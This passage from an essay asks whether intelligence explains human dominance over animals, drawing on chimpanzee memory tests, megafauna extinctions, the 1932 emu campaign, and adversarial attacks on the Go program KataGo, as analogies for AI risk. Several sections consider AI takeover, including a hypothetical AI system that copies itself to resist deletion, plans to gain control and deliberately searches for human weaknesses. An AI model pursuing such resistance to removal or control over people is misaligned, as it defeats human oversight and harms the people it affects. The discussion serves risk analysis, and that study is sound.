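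Roberts and Quillinan tested Matsuzawa's related suggestion that the meanings people attach to numerals burden their memory. If so, people should do better with symbols that mean little to them. The online game therefore included sets of letters, shades of colour, arrows and arbitrary shapes. Players got about 10% fewer of these right than numerals, and nobody did significantly better with any of them than with numerals. People know numerals far better than arbitrary shapes, which may have hidden a small benefit, but the result does not support the hypothesis.

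The trade-off is also meant to explain a human deficit that may not exist. If a person can match Ayumu after practice, humans did not lose the ability as they evolved, at least for five numerals. The hypothesis could still hold in a weaker form, in which language changed only what people habitually pay attention to, and practice can reverse the change. A stronger version, in which humans lost the ability itself, would hold only if people still failed at eight or nine numerals after training as long as Ayumu's.

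Even then, comparing two species could not show which of them had changed. Humans may have lost a better memory for scenes after the two lines separated, or chimpanzees may have gained one. Tests on gorillas and orangutans could help, since a trait shared by all the great apes except humans is more likely to be ancestral. The case for a trade-off in muscle is stronger because a slow fibre physically takes the place of a fast one, whereas nobody has shown that language takes up room that visual memory would otherwise use.

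Despite these problems, CARTA's *Cognitive Trade-off Hypothesis*, a reference entry from a research centre on human origins, treats chimpanzees' superior short-term memory as fact.

Other researchers think that human memory for sequences improved along with language. European Scientist's *Learning sequential information separates humans from other primates* reports a 2023 study in which Johan Lind, Magnus Enquist and colleagues tested whether great apes remember the order of events as people do. They concluded that the apes do not, and that memory for sequences was essential to human language and planning. This is compatible with Ayumu's result, because his task did not require him to remember an order he had just seen. He had spent years learning the order of the numerals and had to remember only where each one was.

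### A game of matching and mismatching

Martin and colleagues tested the trade-off hypothesis in a different way. They reasoned that a chimpanzee's good eye for detail and patterns should help it keep track of a rival's choices, so they had pairs of chimpanzees play a simple competitive game. The players sat at separate touch screens, and each chose the left or right square. The *matcher* won food if both chose the same side, and the *mismatcher* won if they chose different sides. After each round, both players learned what the other had chosen.

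Game theory predicts how often good players should choose each side. The prediction is a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. Suppose that matching on the left pays the matcher a, matching on the right pays b, and the mismatcher chooses right with probability q. The matcher then expects a(1 − q) from choosing left and bq from choosing right. If one of these were larger, the matcher would keep choosing that side and the mismatcher could exploit it. At equilibrium they are therefore equal:

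a(1 − q) = bq, so q = a / (a + b)

If both matches earn the same reward, q is 0.5. If a match on the left earns three times the reward of one on the right, q is 0.75, and if it earns four times as much, q is 0.8. Oddly, changing the matcher's rewards changes what the mismatcher should do. The matcher should still choose each side half the time, because the mismatcher's rewards have not changed.

The chimpanzees' average choices were very close to these predictions in all three games that they played.

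| Game | Predicted share of right choices by mismatchers | Chimpanzees' actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Equal rewards for the matcher | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Unequal rewards | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| "Inspection game", more unequal rewards | 0.80 | 0.79 |

Two groups of people, one in Japan and one in Bossou, Guinea, played only the inspection game. Their choices differed from the prediction by an average of 0.13, while the chimpanzees' differed by 0.02. The chimpanzees played many more rounds, but they were still closer to the prediction over their first 400, the number that the people played. The chimpanzees also responded faster, in about 660 milliseconds compared with 900, and adjusted more strongly to their opponents' earlier choices.

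Martin and colleagues acknowledge that the chimpanzees were mothers playing their own offspring, while the people were strangers, and that the chimpanzees played for food and had long experience with touch screens. They argue that kinship should have made the chimpanzees less competitive, and that motivation cannot explain the gap because unpaid people in Japan and highly paid people in Bossou played alike. They also note that people in other experiments have missed the equilibrium by similar amounts. Experience with touch screens is harder to rule out, particularly as an explanation for the chimpanzees' speed.

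Average choices can also hide bad play. A player who always alternates between left and right chooses each side half the time, but an opponent who notices the pattern will win every round. In about a quarter of the chimpanzees' sessions, a player strongly favoured one side of the screen. Martin and colleagues left these sessions out when they compared how fast the two species learned, which makes the difference in learning less certain, and it was only modestly significant to begin with (p = 0.04).

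Playing closer to equilibrium also doesn't mean winning more. In the game with q = 0.75, if a match on the left earns 3 and one on the right earns 1, the matcher expects 0.75 from either choice against a mismatcher who plays the equilibrium strategy, so neither choice is worse. The best response to an opponent with a habit is to exploit it, which means leaving equilibrium. Chimpanzees and people each played only their own species, so the experiment doesn't show which species would win against the other.

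The people also had to play without talking. This wouldn't matter much in a game where one player's gain is the other's loss, but Martin and colleagues expect humans to outperform other species in games that reward coordination. The experiment is reasonable evidence that chimpanzees are at least as good as people at adjusting to a rival in a simple repeated game. It is weak evidence about memory, which the researchers suggest as one possible reason for the result but did not measure.

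### Whether the argument needs a mental weakness

Ayumu's scores with eight and nine numerals, which no trained person is known to have matched, can still support the claim that chimpanzees beat people at some memory tasks. But the scores come from one animal at one task, without a fair human comparison. Chimpanzees may also have an advantage in the matching game, but it tests a mental skill other than memory.

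Even a single small chimpanzee advantage would illustrate Russell's point in reply to Kelly that one species can control another without leading on every dimension of intelligence. His reasoning would hold even if this example turned out to be false.

An AI system's weaknesses are often mental, such as failing at a kind of reasoning that most people find easy. Human weakness in strength or smell is a poor guide to whether such a system could prevail, because people overcame those weaknesses by thinking. A closer precedent would be a species that came to dominate others despite a serious mental weakness.

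Ayumu's lead would not be that precedent even if it were real. Humans can hunt, farm and build weapons without being able to remember nine numerals after a glance, so being bad at it could not have held them back. Anyone who needs the numerals can also photograph the screen.

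## The limits of human dominance in time and across species

The evidence does not fit well with the idea that individual intelligence gives humans their power over other animals. If the idea were right, people should have gained that power soon after they evolved modern brains, and cleverer animals should usually dominate less clever ones. But people with brains as large as ours lived for a very long time without controlling much of the natural world, and leopards still kill chimpanzees. In 1932 the Australian army attacked a large population of emus with machine guns and had little success.

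### The disappearance of large animals

The earliest large-scale evidence of human power over other species is the extinction of most of the world's largest land animals. Researchers call large animals *megafauna* and often set the minimum at about 45 kg. Our World in Data, a website that publishes global statistics, counts more than 178 species of large mammals that died out between 52,000 and 9,000 BC.

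The heaviest animals were the most likely to die out. *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues, 2024) reports that only 11 of the 57 species of plant-eating land mammals that weighed a tonne or more survived. Mammoths, giant ground sloths and many relatives of the elephant and rhinoceros disappeared, as did predators such as the sabre-toothed cats. Very few small mammals died out on the continents. No other extinction of the past 66 million years was so concentrated among large animals.

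The extinctions also happened at very different times in different places. The table lists the dates from Svenning's review next to approximate dates for when people arrived.

| Place | People arrived (years ago) | Large animals disappeared (years ago) |
|---|---|---|
| Australia and New Guinea | 65,000 to 50,000 | 60,000 to 40,000 |
| The Americas | 23,000 to 15,000 | from 20,000–15,000 until 7,000–5,000 |
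| Madagascar | disputed, 10,000 to 1,500 | about 1,000 |
| New Zealand | about 750 | about 600 |

Australia lost all its land species of 50 kg or more, while Africa lost only 21% of its large mammals, the smallest share of any continent. A common explanation is that African animals evolved alongside humans and had time to adapt as human hunting improved, whereas animals elsewhere met skilled hunters suddenly.

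### People or climate

Researchers have argued for two centuries about what caused the extinctions. Svenning and colleagues conclude that people were the main cause and that climate had little influence. They point out that the ice ages of the previous million years or so, some of them colder than the last one, brought no comparable losses. Elephant relatives had survived many severe climate changes over 18 million years in Europe and 16 million in North America before they vanished from both continents.

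Some of the most precise evidence of when large plant-eaters declined comes from a fungus that grows on dung. Its spores collect in lake mud, so a drop in spores indicates that the animals had become scarce. In eastern North America the spores declined about 14,000 to 13,000 years ago, before the sudden cold period that many researchers had blamed for the animals' decline. In Australia they declined about 41,000 years ago, when the climate was not changing much.

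Other evidence is less favourable to this view. In south-eastern Brazil the decline in spores overlaps with a shift to a wetter climate, and DNA from Arctic soils links the numbers of some large animals to climate. Svenning and colleagues reply that the same species had survived many similar climate changes. *Warming, thresholds and extinctions*, a review of how past warming affected life, calls the role of environmental change "multifaceted" and cites evidence that such change made species more vulnerable. Climate could therefore have weakened populations that hunters then wiped out.

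*The state of the late Quaternary megafauna extinction debate* (2025) examined 360 papers. Of these, 82 named people as the main cause of the extinctions, 82 named climate, 71 proposed a mixture, and about a third named no main cause. In ecology journals, 36% of papers favoured people and 17% favoured climate. In journals on the geology and climate of the past 2.6 million years, 31% favoured climate and 15% favoured people. Most archaeology papers named no main cause.

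Counting papers measures disagreement rather than the strength of each case, and the sample goes back to 1959. But the regional pattern is informative. In almost all studies of islands, researchers blame people for the extinctions, whereas in studies of Eurasia and the Arctic they mostly blame climate. In Australia, some researchers argue that the fossil record is too patchy to show a single wave of extinction, and that some species survived for tens of thousands of years after people arrived.

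People were probably the main cause of the losses worldwide, because climate alone does not explain why the losses came at such different times or fell so heavily on large animals. Climate may still have mattered a good deal in the far north.

### How small bands could destroy a species

Hunters could have caused these extinctions without killing many animals in any one year. Suppose a population of N animals would grow by a share r each year without hunting, and hunters kill a share h. The next year's population is

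N × (1 + r − h)

so it shrinks whenever h is greater than r. Large animals breed slowly. An elephant usually has one calf every four or five years, so r is small.

If a population of 10,000 animals could grow by 5% a year and people killed 6%, it would shrink by 1% a year. About 8,200 animals would remain after 20 years, a loss that hunters might not notice, and only one would remain after about 900 years. Small animals that breed quickly could survive much heavier hunting, which would explain why so few of them disappeared.

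This calculation assumes that people kept killing the same share of the animals even when few were left. Hunters who ate only mammoths would have gone hungry before killing them off, but excavations indicate that many early hunter-gatherers also ate plants, small game and fish. This varied diet could have made extinction more likely, because people could live on other food and still kill the last mammoths they met, though some researchers treat it as evidence against overhunting.

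This kind of extinction is a weak form of dominance. The hunters affected the mammoth's survival but could hardly have decided it, since a band that stopped hunting could not make its neighbours stop too. Modern Europeans can make such a decision. Svenning and colleagues report that Europe's grey wolf population has grown by more than 1,800% since the 1960s, partly because people have become more tolerant of wolves.

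### Modern brains without modern power

In *Better without AI*, David Chapman argues that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. Important technologies began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, he writes, apparently because culture evolved, not because people became innately more intelligent. A commenter quotes this passage on the LessWrong post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*.

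Humans became dominant long after the species appeared, though how long after depends on what counts as dominance. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old. If human dominance began with the extinctions of about 60,000 years ago, the species lacked it for the first 80% of its history. If it began with farming about 12,000 years ago, the species lacked it for the first 96%.

Chapman's version is too strong in two respects. If people caused most of the extinctions, they had great power over large animals long before the last few thousand years. Earlier humans also made heavy wooden spears 400,000 years ago. The nearest chimpanzee equivalent is a branch that some chimpanzees in Senegal sharpen with their teeth to stab small primates called bushbabies. Svenning and colleagues mention evidence that hominins before *Homo sapiens* contributed to the loss of large animals in Africa. If they did,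 a brain smaller than ours was enough for some of this power.

Someone who credits the brain for human dominance could also reply that early *Homo sapiens* did not yet have a fully modern one. Fossil skulls suggest that the brain had reached its present size by 300,000 years ago, but that its shape grew rounder gradually and became fully modern only between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago, close to the time of the first great extinctions. Nobody knows how much the change in shape affected people's thinking.

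A better reply is that knowledge grows slowly at first, even if brains cause the growth. If a society's knowledge doubles at regular intervals, half of what it knows always dates from the latest interval. Steady doubling from a small start therefore looks like a long period in which almost nothing happens, followed by a sudden rise. So humans could have become powerful late even if the crucial change in the brain came long before. But the delay counts against the idea that a modern brain gives its owner control over other species without a long build-up of knowledge.

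### The Neanderthals

In most of these cases, people faced animals with much smaller brains, but the Neanderthals of Europe and western Asia were a more equal rival. Their brains were about as large as ours, and they were shorter, heavier and more muscular than we are. They made stone tools, hunted large animals and produced glue from birch bark. *Homo sapiens* was living in Europe by about 45,000 years ago, and the Neanderthals had disappeared by about 40,000 years ago.

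In a 2015 remark that AI Impacts quotes, Bostrom asks why neither chimpanzees nor Neanderthals "flicked the off switch to humanity". He answers that people are an intelligent adversary who can foresee threats and plan around them. This explains the case of chimpanzees well, but Neanderthals could plan too, so it doesn't explain why humans survived and Neanderthals didn't.

Researchers have proposed several explanations:

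- Neanderthals lived in small, scattered groups, so inbreeding and bad luck could have finished them off.
- *Homo sapiens* had wider social networks, which spread new tools and gave people help in bad years.
- *Homo sapiens* may have been better at language or planning, because similar size does not mean that the two brains worked alike.
- Rapid changes of climate broke up the Neanderthals' habitat.
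- The newcomers absorbed some of them. Most people with ancestry from outside Africa carry about 1% to 2% Neanderthal DNA.

These explanations are compatible with each other, and the evidence doesn't show which mattered most. None requires a large advantage. A population that shrinks by 3% in each generation of 25 years loses 99.8% of its members in 5,000 years. By definition, a decisive ability needs a large enough lead, but over thousands of years even a very small lead may be enough.

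Greater strength did not save the Neanderthals, and it may have hurt them, because a heavier, more muscular body needs more food. But their extinction is weak evidence that the cleverer side wins, since nobody has shown that *Homo sapiens* was cleverer.

### Elephants, moths and leopards

*Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* points out that the usual comparison between people and chimpanzees is a sample of one. Its author looked for other places where clever and less clever animals live together, and knew of no general pattern in which the cleverer ones wipe out their enemies or control the area. For example, chimpanzees share parts of Africa with lions and leopards, which sometimes kill them. The examples are sound, though the post surveys no data and its author calls it "underinformed musings".

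AI Impacts' example of elephants and moths is informative even though the two animals rarely want the same thing, because dominance is a power that a species can have without using it. Elephants do not have that power over moths. If moths began to eat all the elephants' food, the elephants could do nothing about it, whereas people could at least spray the trees.

The leopard is a stronger counterexample because leopards and chimpanzees are in conflict. A chimpanzee can make simple tools, remember who its allies are and learn numerals, but these abilities don't reliably protect it from an ambush at night. An unarmed person alone in the same forest would be in much the same danger. Things that other people have made, such as houses, lamps and guns, protect most people from leopards.

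Another comment on the post explains how a less intelligent animal can win a single encounter. It uses the *Hawk-Dove game*, which the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced in 1973. Two animals want the same piece of food, and each can fight or give way. Suppose the food is worth 2 points and losing a fight costs 6. The average result for each animal is then:

| | The other fights | The other gives way |
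|---|---|---|
| Fight | −2 | 2 |
| Give way | 0 | 1 |

If both animals fight, each has an even chance of gaining 2 or losing 6, an average of −2. If both give way, they share the food. Against an opponent that always fights, the best choice is to give way and get 0. An animal clever enough to work this out therefore leaves the food to one that never considers retreating.

Many real encounters are like this. A person who meets a bear on a path usually backs away, regardless of their mathematical ability. But the rewards and harms are fixed in the game, while people can change them in real life. The person can come back with a rifle, which makes a fight much more dangerous for the bear and much less dangerous for the person. Chimpanzees have no comparable way to change their contest with leopards.

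### The emu campaign of 1932

In his talk *Superintelligence* (2016), the software developer Maciej Ceglowski uses people's struggles with animals to argue against fears of superintelligent AI. He says that Stephen Hawking could not have talked a cat into its carrier, despite being far more intelligent than the cat. He then gives an example of a group of people with technology failing against animals. Australian troops with fast trucks and machine guns set out to massacre emus, but the emus adopted guerrilla tactics and won.

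The real campaign was much smaller than this comic version. After the First World War, Australian governments settled ex-soldiers on farmland, some of it poor land in Western Australia. In 1932 about 20,000 emus moved into the wheat fields there. They ate and trampled the crop and broke fences, which let in rabbits. The farmers asked for machine guns, and the government sent an officer, Major Gwynydd Meredith, with two gunners, two guns and 10,000 rounds of ammunition.

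On 2 November, the soldiers' first day, a group of about 50 emus scattered in all directions. Two days later the soldiers hid and waited for about 1,000 birds to come close, but a gun jammed after they had killed about a dozen. They also tried shooting from a moving truck but could not aim. Emus run at about 30 mph (48 km/h), faster than any human sprinter. By 8 November the soldiers had used 2,500 rounds to kill 200 birds, according to Scientific American's *The Great Emu War*. Other accounts put the number killed as low as 50.

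A second attempt began on 13 November and went better, with about 100 kills a week by December. Meredith's final report claimed 986 kills with 9,860 rounds, and another 2,500 birds that had died of their wounds. In Popular Science's *Emus once faced down the Australian army—and won*, the historian Murray Johnson points out that nobody could have known how many birds were wounded. Exactly ten rounds per kill is also suspiciously neat. Toy (2024), in *The bizarre story of when Australia went to war with emus—and lost*, gives a total of about 2,500 killed, which may come from Meredith's estimate of the wounded.

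If Meredith's count of confirmed kills is right, the campaign killed about 5% of the emus. Including the wounded raises this to 17%. Johnson thought the shooting probably increased the damage, because the birds trampled more wheat as they fled. But a local newspaper, the *Coolgardie Miner*, wrote in 1935 that the guns had saved what was left of the crop.

Even if each of the campaign's 10,000 rounds had killed an emu, half of the birds would have survived. The government assigned three men to the problem for about five weeks, and some historians suspect that it mainly wanted to be seen helping the farmers. The campaign is therefore a poor test of what human intelligence can do against birds when people make a serious effort.

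### Bounties and fences

Once the government paid farmers for each emu they killed, they killed far more than the soldiers had. Scientific American reports 57,034 kills in six months of 1934. Australian Geographic's *Looking back* gives about 284,700 for Western Australia between 1945 and 1960.

| Period | Method | Emus killed | Average per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| November–December 1932 | Soldiers | 986 | about 770 |
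| Six months of 1934 | Bounty | 57,034 | about 9,500 |
| 1945–1960 | Bounty | about 284,700 | about 1,500 |

Australian Geographic calls the bounty the most effective measure, while Discover Wildlife's *Australian officials declared war on this giant bird after it destroyed crops* says it had little effect on emu numbers. Both can be right. The later bounty removed about 18,000 birds a year, or about 3% of Australia's present population of more than 600,000, although nobody knows how many emus Western Australia had at the time. Emus can easily replace such losses because a female can lay ten or more eggs in a season, whereas a 6% loss would have wiped out the slow-breeding animals in the earlier calculation.

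A much heavier flightless bird, *Genyornis newtoni*, did die out in Australia during the great extinctions. One proposed explanation is that people collected its eggs. If so, hunter-gatherers with fire and baskets eliminated a large bird, which machine-gunners later failed to do with the emu.

Fences worked better than guns against the emus. *State Barrier Fence*, a page from Western Australia's agriculture department (DPIRD), says that workers built the first barriers between 1902 and 1907 to keep out rabbits. The barriers failed to stop the rabbits but later proved useful against migrating emus. After decades of culls and bounties, the state spent £52,000 on another 135 miles (217 km) of fencing around its wheat areas. *Emus on the move* (Sexton, 1976) reports that in the winter of 1976 the fences stopped about 50,000 emus at the edge of the farmland, more than twice as many as had invaded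 in 1932.

The barrier is now about 1,350 km long. Major emu migrations happen about one year in seven, according to Australian Geographic's *Controversy over WA’s rabbit-proof fence plans*. The Conversation's *All cost, little benefit* reports that a large proportion of the migrating birds starve, die tangled in the wire or are shot. Guidance from DBCA, the state's conservation agency, classes the emu as both a farm pest and a protected native species. Landowners need a licence to kill one, except in special open seasons when birds gather at the fences.

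People therefore dominate emus in the sense that they decide where the birds may go, when anyone may shoot them and whether the law protects them. The emus eventually lost access to much of the disputed land, although an Australian politician had joked in 1932 that any medals should go to the birds, which had "won every round so far".

This weakens the comfort that Ceglowski offers. In his comparison, the Australians stand for the AI and the emus stand for humanity. Russell's gorilla problem concerns supremacy and autonomy as well as survival, and emus have neither supremacy nor autonomy. The campaign does support the more modest conclusion that a more intelligent side can fail badly when it commits few resources, uses the wrong method and faces an opponent that scatters. The Australians also had decades to try something else.

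### Being hard to remove and being in control

Mosquitoes are a harder case for the idea that intelligence brings dominance, because people have fought them for more than a century at great expense and they still spread deadly diseases. The World Health Organization estimates that malaria, which some mosquitoes carry, killed about 610,000 people in 2024.

Mosquitoes have almost no intelligence and cannot plan, but they can withstand human attempts to control them because they breed quickly. A female can lay more than a hundred eggs at a time, and in warm weather the young can become adults in about two weeks. If an insecticide kills all but a few resistant mosquitoes, the survivors' offspring, most of them also resistant, soon replace the dead. Within a few years the insecticide may hardly work.

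People can still win against such pests under the right conditions. They have eliminated malaria from most of Europe and North America by draining wetlands, spraying insecticide and treating patients. On the remote island of South Georgia, conservationists dropped poisoned bait from helicopters to kill the rats, and declared the island free of them in 2018. Rats could not easily return across the ocean, whereas in a city a few survivors or newcomers would soon have restored the population.

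Humans can fail to remove a pest without losing control to it. They lack full dominance over mosquitoes because they cannot reliably control how many there are. To dominate humans, mosquitoes would need that kind of control over people. They have had a little of it, since malaria long made some land dangerous to settle. But most malaria deaths occur in Africa, where the human population has grown more than sixfold since 1950. Mosquitoes cannot decide to take land, and they can respond to a new treatment only by breeding and dying until resistance spreads.

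The same distinction applies to machines. A harmful program that copied itself faster than people could delete it might remain a dangerous nuisance for years, but that alone would not let it decide what happened to humanity. An AI system that could also plan would be different, because it could use its resistance to removal to gain other things.

### A threshold for intelligence

*Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* suggests that there is a divide in intelligence between humans and other animals, and that a species on the more intelligent side beats those on the other. Among species on the same side, differences in intelligence may matter much less than teeth, numbers or speed of breeding. This would explain why people control chimpanzees but chimpanzees don't control leopards.

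Commenters propose several abilities as the divide: making weapons better than any animal's natural ones, building shelter and storing food, and accumulating knowledge over many generations. The last has the best evidence. Chimpanzees teach each other a few things, but they lose most of what individuals discover.

A simple model shows why such an ability could have a threshold. Suppose each generation passes on a share s of what it knows and adds discoveries equal to a share g. Its knowledge, K, then becomes

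K × (s + g)

in the next generation. Knowledge grows if s + g is more than 1 and shrinks if it is less.

Suppose that in two species, each generation adds 3% to the knowledge it inherits. If the first species passes on 95% of its knowledge and the second passes on 99%, their knowledge is multiplied by about 0.98 and 1.02 per generation. After 200 generations, the first species has less than 2% of what it started with, and the second has about 50 times as much. Two species of almost equal ability can therefore end up with very different amounts of power, and it would be hard to see why by comparing individuals.

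One commenter supports this view with *The Secret of Our Success*, a book by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. Henrich describes European explorers who died in places where local people lived comfortably, because the explorers had not learned the local methods. He also describes isolated societies that lost complex technology such as boats when their populations became too small. In the model, a small group has fewer inventors and fewer experts to learn from, so both g and s fall. The commenter also cites Henrich's claim that chimpanzees have better working memory than people, but Ayumu's results do not establish this.

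Bostrom argues that the brain makes this accumulation possible, while critics of the argument give more credit to culture. Neither seems to be enough by itself. A human child raised by chimpanzees would have little more power than they do, and a chimpanzee raised in a human home cannot absorb human culture, as Ai's years of training with nine numerals suggest. One commenter goes too far in calling the individual intelligence of humans and chimpanzees "virtually the same", because learning a language or a trade from other people takes intelligence.

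If, as the threshold reply holds, moths, elephants, chimpanzees and leopards are all below the threshold, their contests are no evidence of what happens above it, and humans are almost the only example. A conflict between people and an advanced AI system would be between two sides above the threshold. The nearest precedent is the contest between *Homo sapiens* and the Neanderthals, who also passed on skills over many generations, and researchers do not know what decided it.

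It is also unclear whether AI could cross another threshold beyond ours. One commenter argues that a species either accumulates knowledge or does not, so AI could at most accumulate it faster than humans do, and the gap between them could not be like the one between humans and chimpanzees. Another replies that speed might be enough to create such a gap, because someone who was awake only one day a month would soon be unable to follow events.

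According to the post, a second threshold is possible, but there was no apparent reason to be, say, 90% confident of one. The history of human power doesn't settle whether one exists, but it suggests that AI would not face the same long delay that people did. People needed many thousands of years to build knowledge from almost nothing, while AI systems begin by training on much of what people have written down.

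## Chess and Go programs that win despite weaknesses

Game programs are a simple example of machines that beat people despite uneven abilities. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, largely by examining far more positions than he could. Go programs later became stronger than any professional, but they still misjudged a pattern that beginners can learn to handle. Once people knew about the pattern, a strong amateur could beat the programs regularly.

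### Search in place of judgement

A chess program looks ahead through possible moves and replies, scores each position where it stops, and picks the move that leads to the best score if both sides play well. The scores come from an *evaluation function*, a formula based on features such as pieces and king safety. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, points out that a program with enough computing power could search every line to the end of the game. It would then need only three scores, for a win, a draw and a loss, and search would completely replace judgement of unfinished positions. Chess is far too big for this in practice.

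*A Gamut of Games* (Schaeffer, 2001) puts Deep Blue's speed at 200 million positions a second and Kasparov's at two. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) gives a lower average of 126 million for the match. At the lower rate, the machine examined about 23 billion positions in three minutes, while Kasparov examined about 360.

This lead in speed helped less than one might expect, because looking four plies further ahead (a ply is one move by one player) multiplies the number of positions by about a thousand. If both sides searched every line equally, a hundred-million-fold lead would add fewer than 11 plies, or about five moves each. Strong players instead follow only a few promising lines, sometimes much deeper than any program could go by searching everything. Deep Blue was also partly selective, reaching about 12 plies on ordinary lines and about 40 where each move nearly forced the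 next.

Kasparov lost the match by only 3.5 to 2.5, so he was probably much better than Deep Blue at choosing which positions to consider and at judging them. Nobody tested the two on single positions, but it is hard to see how else he could have kept the match so close.

But speed did not make up for every weakness. In 1984 the chess master David Levy beat the program Cray Blitz 4–0, although they were of similar strength, by exploiting weaknesses typical of computers. Kasparov did the same to an earlier Deep Blue in 1996. He was level after four games, worked out what the machine did badly, and won the last two. Before the rematch IBM's team more than doubled the number of chess chips, but Campbell and colleagues spent most of their time on the evaluation function, which grew from about 6,400 features to more than 8,000. Search compensated for weak evaluation only once the evaluation was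 good enough, much as planning could help the invented species A only if it could grip a spear.

### The ring that KataGo misjudged

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest Go program with public code, learned mainly by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and the program then searches ahead. Researchers measure this search in *visits*, and about 64 visits per move are enough for KataGo to play better than any human.

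Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. The program played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and could check what the copy's network would do in any position. Training the best version took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

That attacker gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. At 10 million visits, which would take a powerful home computer over an hour per move, it still won 72% of 50 games. KataGo's estimate of its own chances typically stayed above 99% for most of a lost game, and often collapsed only one move before the capture.

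The attacker is otherwise a poor player. It beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it loses to amateurs, so no single scale of Go strength can rank all of them. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, learned the method from the attacker's games and won more than 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

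A likely cause is that KataGo used a shortcut. A contributor to *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, a LessWrong discussion, suggests that the network counts the empty points around a group by passing totals from each stone to its neighbours. This would work in more than 99.9% of cases, but in a closed ring the total could travel all the way round and be added again. The contributor blames both the type of network, which processes the board in small patches, and the scarcity of rings in the training games.

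Later work makes the type of network a less likely cause of the weakness. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues built a Go program on a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, and ring attacks beat it too. They now suspect self-play, because a program whose only opponent shares its weakness gets little practice defending it.

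A small calculation shows how a program can be so strong and so easy to beat. Suppose it wins a share a of ordinary games and a share b of games with a ring, and that rings appear in a share p of games. Its overall win rate is

(1 − p)a + pb

If a program wins 99% of games without rings and 3% of games with them, and rings appear in one game in a thousand, it wins 98.9% of its games overall, and hardly anyone notices the weakness. Against an opponent who can force a ring every time, its win rate drops to 3%. The program's best skills decide the result unless an opponent can steer the game toward its weakest one.

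### Retraining and new attacks

From December 2022, KataGo's developers defended against this specific attack by starting 0.08% of the program's practice games from positions with rings. The original attack soon stopped working, but the researchers trained new attackers against the improved networks. The table combines results from Wang's and Tseng's papers with figures from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the same group.

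| KataGo network | Attacker | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, before retraining | Original | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | Original | 32 | 0% |
| May 2023 | Retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | Newer | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | Newer | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | Newest | 65,536 | 56% |

The last two rows show that after about a year and a half of training on rings, KataGo still lost more than half its games to a new version of the attack, even with a thousand times the search it needs to outplay people. They don't show that KataGo got worse, because the two rows involve different attackers.

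Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that doesn't require a ring of stones. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, then can't take one back because of a rule against repeating positions. The attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, but won less often when KataGo searched more.

The team then tried a longer defence, training an attacker and a defender in turn over nine rounds. The final defender reliably beat the earlier attackers. A fresh attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing, beat it in 81% of games at 512 visits. According to *Iterated adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, this fell to 4% at 4,096 visits, so extra search was a good defence against that attacker. But the last attacker from the nine rounds won 42% of games even at 65,536 visits.

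People find all the rings about equally easy to handle, and a player can explain the danger to a novice. KataGo learned to defend against particular rings without learning the general idea. David Wu, who created KataGo, said in Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

### Could an animal find a gap in people?

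KataGo beat everyone for years even though it couldn't handle rings of stones correctly, so a missing skill doesn't always prevent victory. But it lost nearly every game once an opponent knew how to exploit that weakness.

Humans' history with other animals is closer to KataGo's years of winning. People have weak noses and poor night vision, but other animals have seldom been able to win a whole contest by exploiting these weaknesses. A leopard can take advantage of poor night vision by attacking in the dark, but it cannot work out why the attack succeeded or organise other leopards to do the same.

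An opponent's weakness can also be hard to find and exploit. Wu, posting as lightvector in the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, says people first noticed the trouble with rings in about 2020 or 2021, but Wang's team knew of nobody who had used it to win before their attacker did. The attacker had a huge number of practice games, an opponent that never changed, and a training method that kept whatever worked.

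Some animals do this in a modest way. At the Uluwatu temple in Bali, macaques steal visitors' glasses and phones and give them back in exchange for food. Younger monkeys learn the trick from others, so it outlasts the monkey that discovered it. Animals can also evolve to exploit weaknesses without understanding them, as mosquitoes do when they bite people.

But people change their behavior in response. A visitor warned about the macaques can put their glasses in a bag, and can protect a hat or phone the same way without another warning. KataGo, by contrast, needed new training for each variation of the ring. Physical weaknesses are harder to fix, since a warning doesn't make anyone immune to malaria, but mosquitoes cannot use malaria to control what people do.

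An animal is therefore unlikely to find a weakness that would end human dominance. An AI system would be more dangerous in this respect, because it could search for human weaknesses deliberately and compare what worked on many people. People can also run copies of an AI system thousands of times to look for its mistakes, an advantage that gorillas never had over people. But in a conflict with a hostile AI system, people might need to know its weakness beforehand, because they might not be able to lose and try again as Pelrine could.

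### The calculator objection

AI Impacts points out that a calculator is better than anyone at sums but dominates nobody, which suggests that even an enormous lead over people can bring no power. The same is true of game programs. KataGo plays better Go than any professional, and professionals use it as a practice partner.

Making a calculator a billion times faster would not change this. It has no aims of its own and does nothing until someone presses a key, and that person gets the benefit. The owner controls the calculator, so its arithmetic is part of the owner's power, just as a bloodhound's nose is part of its handler's power.

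The objection therefore refutes the claim that a large lead in any ability brings dominance. The argument from human dominance depends on a narrower claim, that dominance comes from a large lead in the abilities that decide a contest, and arithmetic alone decides very few contests. But if people call an ability decisive only after seeing who won, the narrower claim can never turn out to be wrong. Its defenders have to name the decisive abilities in advance and explain how an AI system could use them to gain control.

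### How a game differs from a contest for control

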